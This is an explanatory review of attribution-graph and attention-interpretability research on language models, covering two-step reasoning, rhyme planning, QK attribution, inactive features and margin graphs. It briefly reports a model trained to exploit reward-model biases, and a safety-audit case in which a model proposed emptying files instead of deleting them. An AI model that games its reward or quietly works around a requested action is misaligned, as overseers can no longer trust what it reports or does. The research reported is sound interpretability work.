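All five swaps worked, but they all used the same prompt. Features for places outside the United States needed four times the strength, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the circuit. At such strengths, the model may behave in ways it never does on ordinary text. Birardi and Paulo ran a larger test of the same idea by swapping states, and most of those swaps worked.

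The graph also has a direct edge from the Dallas features to "say Austin" that bypasses the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut, but the swaps do not show how much each contributes. Suppose the Texas features add 3 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 1. Setting the Texas features to zero would leave the 1 from the shortcut. The experiments instead set them to −2 times their original value, which would make the total −6 + 1 = −5. The model would not answer "Austin", even if the shortcut alone could have produced that answer.

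Strong interventions can make a minor path look decisive. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of the model trained to exploit biases in the system that scores its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph had a weak path through the features for these biases and stronger paths from ordinary cooking features. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "Vegetables".

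### Planning a rhyme

A language model produces one token at a time, and Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to write most of a line of verse before choosing a last word that rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

In the graph for "rabbit", features for the sound of "it" activate features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line begins. These word features have positive edges to features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit". They appear to be the model's ordinary features for these words, rather than special ones for planning.

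Here X is the planned word, and Y includes the end of the line and the words leading up to it. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break raised the probability of "habit" from 19% to 95% when the line was written as far as "starving". When only "His hunger was" had been written, the same suppression changed the rest of the line to "a powerful habit". An intervention to make the line end in "green" worked only at the line break.

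They also let the model write the whole second line 500 times under each condition. Lindsey and colleagues give the most common final words:

| Intervention at the line break | Final words |
|---|---|
| None | "habit" 34%, "it" 34%, "rabbit" 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "it" 44%, "habit" 26%, "rabbit" 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "it" 30%, all others about 1% or less |
| Suppress both and insert "green" | "green" 73% |

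The features control whether the line ends in "rabbit". But when both planned words were suppressed, almost a third of the lines still ended in "it", often with a rhyme such as "snag it". The rhyme can therefore influence the end of the line without going through either planned word.

In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the inserted word in 70% of cases. This figure measures how well someone can control the ending from the line break, but it is weak evidence of how often the model plans. In one of the published successes, a line ending in "green" follows one ending in "Claude", which doesn't rhyme with it. Another ends in "hare" after the researchers inserted "rabbit", so the intervention may sometimes convey a meaning instead of an exact word.

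Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features.

### Planning in models of different sizes

Hanna and Ameisen define *latent planning* by two conditions. A model plans forward if its representation of a word causes it to output that word at least two tokens later. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write a context in which the word fits. On the prompt "The capital of Texas", a model might already represent Austin and later output it. But this would count as backward planning only if the Austin representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow anyway.

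They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the word after that should be "accountant". All five models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models never chose "an". The 4B model sometimes did, and the 8B model did so more often, but only the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

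The graphs contain features for "accountant" that activate features for saying "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero on prompts where a model had succeeded, its performance fell. When they multiplied the features by five on prompts where it had failed, its performance improved, even in the 4B and 8B models. Both effects occurred almost entirely in the "an" cases. This makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs a planned noun only to override it.

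The "accountant" features could also have bypassed the intermediate step by raising the logit of "an" directly. When the researchers repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, the effects were much weaker, so the features for saying "an" seem to matter. Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word. But the models showed similar planning on a task where the answer to a subtraction determines whether to write "is" or "are", and it is hard to see "is 1 dog" as one word. The smaller models could work out the answer but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Results were weaker on a third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

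The results on rhyming couplets differed from Claude's. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 opening lines, and the 14B model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. The larger models' graphs show little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, the model retrieves the required sound from the end of the first line.

The researchers then suppressed the features for this sound and inserted those for another. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which supports forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but this didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With the intervention still in place, the models produced it just as often after the original words.

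This test is stricter than the one on Claude, because the wording of a line can change without making the new ending fit better. The difference between the models may still be real, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is much more capable than these Qwen models, and Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning developed before backward planning as model size increased. In a few couplets, the larger models did have features for a specific upcoming word. Activating these features while the models continued short stories sometimes produced whole phrases that led up to the word, such as "in the night", and this happened more often in larger models.

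### Replications and an extension to images

The two-step result has more support from other groups than the planned rhyme does. Hanna and Ameisen note that circuits for such questions in Gemma 2 2B look similar to those in Claude, a far larger model. Arora and colleagues ablated Dallas and Texas neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and their results also fit the two-step account. They used no trained dictionary, so the agreement is unlikely to come from how transcoders learn features.

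Lindsey and colleagues describe two separate implementations of attribution graphs, besides circuit-tracer, in their collection of replications. The research group EleutherAI built a library called Attribute, and Goodfire wrote an internal version. Together, the three implementations reproduced many of the original findings, but mostly in small models, where the mechanisms were often less interesting.

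Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, which converts each image into 256 tokens and processes them alongside the text. They gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", and the resulting graph contained features for the appearance of Mars. When they suppressed these features and activated features from the graph for a picture of Earth, both the later features and the output changed to concepts related to Earth.

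The graph suggests that the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand because features for hands in general strongly activate features for "five", which outweigh those for "six".

However, Yang and colleagues ran their interventions with transcoders in place of the model's MLPs, so the Mars swap shows that this replacement model uses the intermediate step, but the original model might not. They studied one model, grouped the features by hand and gave no success rate. They also warn that in visual arithmetic, it is hard to tell features that carry out a calculation from features that only represent its result. For example, if a feature for "3" is active when the model is given a picture of 1 + 2, that does not show how the model arrived at 3.

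### How often the graphs are informative

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify, and they chose the prompts themselves, so it doesn't estimate how often the method would work in ordinary use. The published examples come from the successful quarter, and the researchers describe them as a biased sample that proves only that certain mechanisms exist.

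Lindsey and colleagues list the situations in which the method tends to fail:

- The prompt is longer than about a hundred tokens.
- The reasoning extends over many sentences, with no single token that decides the answer.
- The model takes many internal steps, and information is lost at each one.
- The text is unusual, so error nodes dominate the graph.
- The question is why the model did *not* do something.
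- The answer repeats an earlier word, and the graph shows little more than an edge from that word.

Short factual questions with one-word answers avoid most of these problems, and a clear intermediate step is easiest to find in them. We therefore can't use the successes to estimate how often models reason in steps. If a graph is unreadable, the model may have used a step that the dictionary missed, or it may not have used one. Selection matters less for a claim about a single prompt, provided the researchers chose the prompt before they knew the result of the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to do this.

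*DifFRACT*, which studies image generation, gives a fuller account of how the researchers chose their cases. They inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. For ten of the experiments, annotators compared the images without knowing which came from an intervention. This makes it less likely that the researchers saw an effect because they expected one, though it doesn't show how often an arbitrary graph would be useful.

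### Use in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, describes the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Its alignment assessment lists attribution graphs among the tools for investigating specific behaviours, along with SAE features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic says it "experimented with" these methods, and most of the assessment relies on tests of behaviour.

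A limited role for attribution graphs fits the evidence from the case studies. Lindsey and colleagues think graphs could help safety audits by revealing steps that a model's answer does not mention. But they warn that the method would very likely miss important computations, so failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

Features are also useful in audits that don't use a graph. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic automatically flagged training transcripts in which certain features were unusually active. One feature, labelled as guilt and shame over wrongdoing, was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. This activity alone does not show that the feature influenced what the model did.

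## Why a head attends where it does

Attribution graphs tend to explain little when a model's answer repeats an earlier word. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit. The answer therefore came from that earlier token, but because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, it doesn't show why attention heads copied "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad".

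Researchers already understood this missing step in much smaller models. Elhage and colleagues found *induction heads* in models with two or more attention layers. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises that token's score. Here, the head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards on this prompt.

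The mechanism is harder to guess for a multiple-choice question. The researchers asked the model what year World War II ended and offered the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the model's answer, "B", to the token "B" and to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)". It doesn't show the decisive step, which is how the model picked out 1945.

### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

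Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is the product of a query, computed from the stream at the attending position, and a key, computed from the stream at the attended position. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the score is

$$s = x_q^\top\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

A sparse autoencoder rewrites both vectors as sums of feature directions $d$, plus a bias and an error:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j\, d_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

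Multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a'_j\,\big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\big) \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

This is called *QK attribution*. Each term measures how much a feature at the attending position and a feature at the attended position together raise or lower the score. The terms add up to the score exactly. The formula leaves out the distance between the tokens, which also affects the score in many current models.

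Ge and colleagues had interpreted the QK side of important heads in their circuits. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later made this analysis a regular part of attribution graphs.

Suppose the text about Aunt Sally also mentions a friend named Tom. The features and numbers below are invented, with activations in brackets:

| Feature on the second "Aunt" | Feature on "Sally" | Weight | Term |
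|---|---|---|---|
| a name comes next (2) | first name (2) | 0.5 | 2 |
| a name comes next (2) | name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 0 | 0 |
| aunt or uncle (1) | first name (2) | −0.5 | −1 |
| aunt or uncle (1) | name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 1 | 3 |
| **Score** | | | **4** |

Only the "first name" feature is active on "Tom", also with a value of 2, so Tom's score is 2 − 1 = 1.

The softmax turns scores into shares of attention that depend on the differences between the scores. If "Sally" and "Tom" were the only candidates, "Sally" would get $e^4/(e^4 + e^1)$, or about 95%. The terms with "first name" add the same amount to both scores, so the preference for "Sally" comes entirely from the last pair. The first pair could still explain why both names get more attention than an ordinary word, so the explanation depends on which words are compared, much as it depends on the choice of a baseline.

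The size of a term also doesn't show how much the attention would change without it. Removing the last pair would lower Sally's share from 95% to 50%, while doubling its term would raise the share only to 99.8%.

Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms, including negative ones, for every position. Some terms matter because they lower the scores of competing tokens, but the researchers have no automatic way to find these, so they look for them by hand.

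The number of terms is another problem, because it grows with the square of the number of active features. With 100 features active at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs of positions, so each head has about 50 million terms. Researchers can list the largest terms first, but they still need to know which heads and positions to examine.

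### Finding the heads behind an edge

Because an edge between transcoder features sums over so many chains of heads, it is hard to work out how much each head contributed. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then involve several heads side by side, but never a chain of them. It splits into a part that passes through attention, a part that passes through the MLP and a part that stays in the stream. The attention part is

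$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_t^\top\, W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ts}$$

where $a$ and $v$ are the activations and decoder vectors of the source $s$ and the target $t$, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from the target's position to the source's. Each term of the sum is the *head loading* of one head. To explain an edge, a researcher finds the heads with the largest loadings and inspects the QK attributions of those heads only.

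The drawback is that edges through MLP layers, which were linear with transcoders, no longer are, so they may hold only very close to the prompt under study. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the alternatives they tried, which use dictionaries for the attention layers, accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

Even after this step, a behaviour may involve many heads. To control the model's answer on the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads compensate when the first ones stop attending.

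Ameisen and colleagues raise a more basic worry, *attention superposition*. A behaviour might be spread over several heads in a way that makes each head's QK circuit misleading on its own. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, also suspect this happens, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

### Induction and multiple choice

On the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues found two steps. First, heads attend from "Sally" back to the "Aunt" before it, mainly because of the feature pair "first name" on "Sally" and "title preceding a name" on "Aunt". These heads give "Sally" features that mark it as the name of an aunt. Later, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

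The researchers tested the second step by suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where the selected heads compute their attention scores, so the information available for copying stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead, which is good evidence that these features direct the attention.

In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the text ends in "Aunt Mary" and the model adds "Sue". Two feature pairs independently raise the attention score. One matches "Mary" with "token after Mary", and the other matches "name of an aunt or uncle" on both the query and key sides. The cross terms are small. A single head can therefore combine several matching rules, though Kamath and colleagues say this account is still greatly simplified.

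For the World War II question, the researchers found a fairly small group of heads that carry the "B" to the end of the prompt. These heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features. Part of the attention score comes from a query-side bias that is the same on every prompt, so the heads always have some tendency to attend to correct answers. Features that represent having to answer a multiple-choice question strengthen this tendency. The researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, and they report that the results supported this mechanism. They could not work out how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

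The researchers also used QK attribution to study how the model answers yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red". They found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model first retrieves the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question. Both graphs have edges from rather similar features on "banana", and they differ mainly in which group of heads carries those edges. An ordinary attribution graph would not show this difference. The *concordance heads* attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and the *discordance heads* attend to it when the colour doesn't. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

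### Pairs that lower attention to the right answer

Feature pairs can also explain why a model gives a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) describes a preliminary experiment with 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance level.

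The model still seemed to represent which answer was right. On about 93% of the questions, the "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. But the heads that normally attend to the correct option often attended to the wrong one, so the error arose in the attention, not in a later layer that reversed the choice.

The researchers traced this to a query feature they call "refuse and redirect". On ordinary text, it is active where the model declines a harmful request and offers something else. In one of these heads, it interacts negatively with "harm detection" features on the key side, at 3.4 standard deviations below the mean of 1,000 random feature pairs. Its interaction with the "correct answer" features was negligible. The usual pairs still raise attention to the correct answer, but the negative pairs compete with them.

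Suppressing "refuse and redirect" brought accuracy back to 93%, even when the researchers suppressed it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads.

The role of the keys is less clear. If harm features lowered the scores of both options equally, the softmax would leave the ratio of attention between the options unchanged. The explanation therefore works only if these features lower the correct option's score more, at least on questions the model gets wrong. As this predicts, strengthening the "harm detection" feature on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%. But weakening it on the correct option did not reliably help. Anthropic suggests that the model's assessment of harm may be spread over more features or layers, and notes that error terms also interact with the refusal feature.

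### Dictionaries for attention layers

QK attribution explains the model's original heads with features that an SAE learned for another purpose. Three other approaches change the units of analysis. One replaces the whole attention layer, another learns features specifically for queries and keys, and the third retrains the model so that its heads attend to fewer tokens.

The simplest dictionary for an attention layer is an SAE trained on the layer's output. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) applied such SAEs to models of up to 2 billion parameters and found features for induction and for short-range and long-range context. These features describe what the heads wrote to the residual stream, but the original heads' attention patterns still determine which positions that information came from.

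*Multitoken transcoders*, described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, give each feature its own attention pattern, which is a weighted mixture of the patterns of the layer's original heads. The weights show which heads a feature relies on, but they don't explain why those heads attend where they do.

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), described in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), also learns new attention patterns. It replaces a layer's heads with many more small ones, only a few of which are active at each token. Each small head writes in a single direction, like a feature in an SAE. Groups of heads share a QK circuit, which keeps the count down to four parameters per head for every dimension of the residual stream, compared with 256 for an ordinary head with 64 internal dimensions.

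The OpenMOSS graphs for Qwen3-1.7B use Lorsa heads as their attention nodes. For each head, Neuronpedia lists the features and feature pairs that contributed most to its attention, so QK attribution is still necessary after Lorsa heads replace the model's original ones.

Luger and colleagues point out a drawback of all three kinds of dictionary. Each unit writes in only one direction, so a head that copies any word it attends to will split into many units, even if it is easier to understand as one behaviour.

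### Query and key transcoders

Another way to reduce the number of feature pairs is to train dictionaries on the attention scores themselves. In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, described two transcoders for each layer of GPT-2, one for queries and one for keys. Both read the stream. For a head $h$, they reconstruct the query at position $t$, the key at position $s$ and the score as

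$$\hat q_{t,h} = b^Q_h + \sum_i a^Q_{t,i}\,u^Q_{i,h}, \qquad \hat k_{s,h} = b^K_h + \sum_j a^K_{s,j}\,u^K_{j,h}, \qquad \hat S_{h,t,s} = \frac{\hat q_{t,h} \cdot \hat k_{s,h}}{8}$$

The activations $a$ are the same for all heads in the layer, while each feature has a separate output vector $u$ for each head. (The 8 is the square root of the 64 dimensions of a GPT-2 head.)

About 10 to 20 features are active per token, with more in later layers. If that holds for both the query and key tokens, a head has between 100 and 400 feature pairs for two given tokens, compared with 10,000 in the earlier example with 100 features. The number of pairs still grows quadratically with the number of features, but a person could read through a list of this length. The explanation can only be as accurate as the features' reconstruction of the activations. These formulas lack the error term that QK attribution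 uses to account for any part of the score the features miss.

### Training a model to attend to fewer tokens

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model itself. They add a gate to every connection between a query $i$ and a key $j$. The gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it opens depends on the same query and key:

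$$G_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output} = \Big[G \odot \text{softmax}\big(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k}\big)\Big]V$$

A closed gate blocks the connection completely, which a softmax alone can't do because it gives every token at least a little attention. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a target close to its original value.

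The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, whose original loss was 2.25. After training, only 0.22% of GPT-2's connections and 0.44% of OLMo's were active. In GPT-2, this is far fewer than one connection per query, so most heads move no information at most tokens.

Circuits in the sparse models were also smaller. On a task that requires copying a letter from a repeated string, 61 heads were needed to explain 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 9 in the sparse version. Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and built ten pruned attribution graphs to compare them. On average, 90% of the attribution behind an edge came from 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Calculating these contributions took minutes per graph instead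 of hours, because closed connections contribute exactly zero.

On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model account for 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the logit of "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. In the sparse model, features for "opposite" and "large" mainly affect the keys, and features for the bracketed text affect the queries.

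Draye and colleagues say this agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a French sentence about the opposite of "petit". But in Claude, the important "opposite" features were on the query side, and suppressing them there made the model predict synonyms of "petit". The two models may split the computation differently between the query and key sides.

The main limitation is that the sparse graph explains the retrained model, which may use different mechanisms from the original even though its loss is similar. The method is therefore more useful to people who can choose which model to deploy than to those who have to explain an existing one.

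### Heads that mislead on a narrow task

The names "induction head" and "concordance head" come from what a head does on a few selected prompts. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues released HeadVis, a tool that shows what a head attends to across a broad range of text, along with its QK attributions. They used it to re-examine heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including some that already had names.

One head was known to help measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also does two unrelated things, connecting the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". The attributions suggested that it did this for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in turn, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

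The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions was misleading in another way, because none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. It seems to attend to whatever the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, for example in sentiment classification or in a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced, because each case involves different features and they have checked only a handful of examples.

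A third head shows why attention patterns are hard to interpret from the tokens alone. When a sentence listed five cities as belonging to a country but one was foreign, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. In ordinary text, the head also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambian features onto the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. So the head was still contrasting a country with something foreign to it, but the information about the foreign country was in the features copied onto the "a".

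A transcoder feature reads one direction and writes one, while a head compares two positions along many dimensions at once. Luger and colleagues expect that some head behaviours cannot be described in terms of single directions, but they hope that most need only two to six dimensions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for such small groups directly by comparing contrasting pairs of inputs. It identified interpretable groups for categories of meaning and for features that bind related items together, and attributed attention scores to them.

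## Features that stay off

An attribution graph contains only the features that are active on the prompt. This keeps it readable, because only a few hundred of the tens of millions of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are active at each token. But a model may give an answer partly because some feature is off, and the graph then omits part of the cause.

### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays and told it to answer in one word. The model apologised that it could find no definite record of such a sports figure. In the graph for the start of the apology, features related to sport promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user activate this group, as do features for unfamiliar names, which seem to be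 active by default whenever a name appears. The model thus appears to decline to answer unless something overrides this default.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Some of the suppressed features are weaker than on the Batkin prompt, and others are inactive.

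An example with invented numbers shows why the graph would miss this. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 3 from the conversation features on both prompts. On the Batkin prompt, its activation is 3. On the Jordan prompt, it also receives −5 from a "known answer" feature, so its preactivation is −2 and it stays off. Each outgoing edge equals the feature's activation times a weight, so all of them are zero and the graph leaves the feature out. The edge of −5 disappears too, because its target is gone. If the "known answer" feature does nothing except suppress refusals, it has no influence on the output in this graph, and pruning removes it.

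Interventions support the explanation. Activating the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes led to answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

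The same features may explain a real error. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. On the Karpathy prompt, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active. Suppressing them strongly enough increased the activity of the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model refuse. It seems that Karpathy's name activated the "known" features, and that these suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked information about his papers. An explanation of the false answer therefore has to include the "can't answer" features, which should have been more active.

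### Finding a suppressed feature with paired prompts

Lindsey and colleagues knew which inactive features to look for on the Jordan prompt because they had already seen them on the Batkin prompt. The strategy is to compare two prompts that differ in one respect and examine the features that are active on either one, even if they are off on the other. Ameisen and colleagues expect it to be important for many analyses.

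Choosing the second prompt requires a hypothesis, in this case that it matters whether the name is familiar. If the second prompt had been about Serena Williams, the comparison would probably have revealed features for different sports, but the "can't answer" features might have been off on both prompts. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that needing a hypothesis removes some of the benefit of attribution graphs, which people can otherwise explore without knowing what to expect.

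They suggest searching automatically for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the example above, ablating the "known answer" feature would raise the "can't answer" feature from −2 to 3, so the search would find it. But if a "known entity" feature also contributed −5, the preactivation would start at −7. Ablating either feature alone would raise it only to −2, and the search would miss it.

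A comparison can also use many prompts. Before the work on Claude, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each SAE feature, they then calculated

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

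where $f$ is the fraction of entities in each group on which the feature is active. The features that best separated the groups across all four types were in the middle layers. One was active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

Amplifying this feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. These interventions were about twice as large as the whole residual stream vector, so they may have pushed the model into an unusual state. Ferrando and colleagues got better evidence by changing the model's weights so that no component could write in the feature's direction, which made refusals much less common. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

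The feature also reduced how much certain heads attend to the entity when they retrieve facts about it. A graph with frozen attention patterns would not show this effect even if it included the feature.

Graphs can show suppression when the features involved are active. *DifFRACT* found active features in an image generator that suppress a competing concept through negative edges. Switching from one concept to the other required changing both the features for the concept that was present and the features that suppressed the alternative.

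### Margins and the margin graph

Inactive features also matter when people use a graph to predict the effects of an intervention. The usual method multiplies each edge weight by the change in the source feature and adds the results to the later features that were active on the prompt. This method assumes the same features stay active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested this assumption on small models.

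Li's graphs connect the features of an SAE in the residual stream to those of another SAE one layer later. Most of the SAEs use the TopK rule, so only the $k$ largest positive preactivations count. A feature's *margin* is the distance that its own preactivation would have to move, with all others fixed, before the feature switches on or off. If $p_j$ is the preactivation of feature $j$ and $\theta_k$ is the $k$th largest preactivation, the margin is

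$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \max(\theta_{k+1},\,0) & \text{if } j \text{ is active} \\ p_j - \max(\theta_k,\,0) & \text{if } j \text{ is inactive} \end{cases}$$

A ReLU feature's margin is its preactivation, and a JumpReLU feature's margin is its preactivation minus its threshold. Unless the margin is exactly zero, it is positive for active features and negative for inactive ones.

The *margin graph* starts from the same edge weights as the standard graph but calculates them for inactive features too. It adds the predicted changes to all preactivations and then applies the TopK rule again:

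$$\text{standard graph:}\quad \hat z_j = \begin{cases} z_j + \delta_j & \text{if } j \text{ was active} \\ 0 & \text{if } j \text{ was inactive} \end{cases}$$

$$\text{margin graph:}\quad \hat z = \text{TopK}(p + \delta)$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ before the intervention, $\hat z_j$ is its predicted activation afterwards, and $\delta_j$ is the predicted change in its preactivation. A letter without a subscript stands for the list of that quantity's values for all features.

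Suppose $k = 2$ and the later SAE has four features, with these invented values:

| Feature | Preactivation | Margin | Predicted change | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| C | 2.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| D | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No preactivation changes by more than 0.5, but B's activation falls from 3 to 0 and C's rises from 0 to 3. The standard graph predicts a small decrease for B and no change for C. If the predicted preactivations are correct, the graph's error is 94% as large as the true change in the activations. Predicting no change would give an error of 100%.

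### How often features switch

Such switches were common in Li's experiments. Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed the set of active features at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing a feature by only 10% changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases. When an ablation changed the set, the features that switched accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

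The following table gives the median error of each graph, as a fraction of the true change:

| Model, layers and activation rule | Standard, feature set to zero | Margin, feature set to zero | Standard, feature reduced by 10% | Margin, feature reduced by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 3 to 4, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, 6 to 7, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
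| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4, TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The standard graph is accurate for small changes but not for ablations of TopK features. Li proves that the margin graph would be exact if the layer between the two SAEs responded linearly to the intervention, so the margin graph's remaining error comes from the layer's nonlinearity.

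A prediction that includes inactive features must also apply the TopK rule again. When Li instead compared every predicted preactivation on the first pair in the table with the cutoff from before the intervention, the median error over interventions of three sizes was 0.516, versus 0.033 for the margin graph. The cutoff moves when other features change, as in the example when B falls. The features with the largest predicted increases were almost never the ones that switched on, because most of them started too far below the cutoff.

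With ReLU, setting a feature to zero moved at least one later feature across zero in 69% of cases, but the later features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. A ReLU activation grows gradually from zero, so crossing zero makes little difference by itself. The ReLU and TopK SAEs also differed in training, but one would expect this contrast from the two activation rules.

### Better activations, worse predictions of the output

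Li next tested whether the margin graph's more accurate activations also predict the model's output better. The prompts had a subject and another noun that differed in number, as in "The author near the cabinets", and the measure was the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, kept the SAE's error term from before the intervention, and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true change. The average errors over 4,893 interventions were:

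| Activations inserted at layer 4 | Error in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| Unchanged activations | 0.237 |
| True activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

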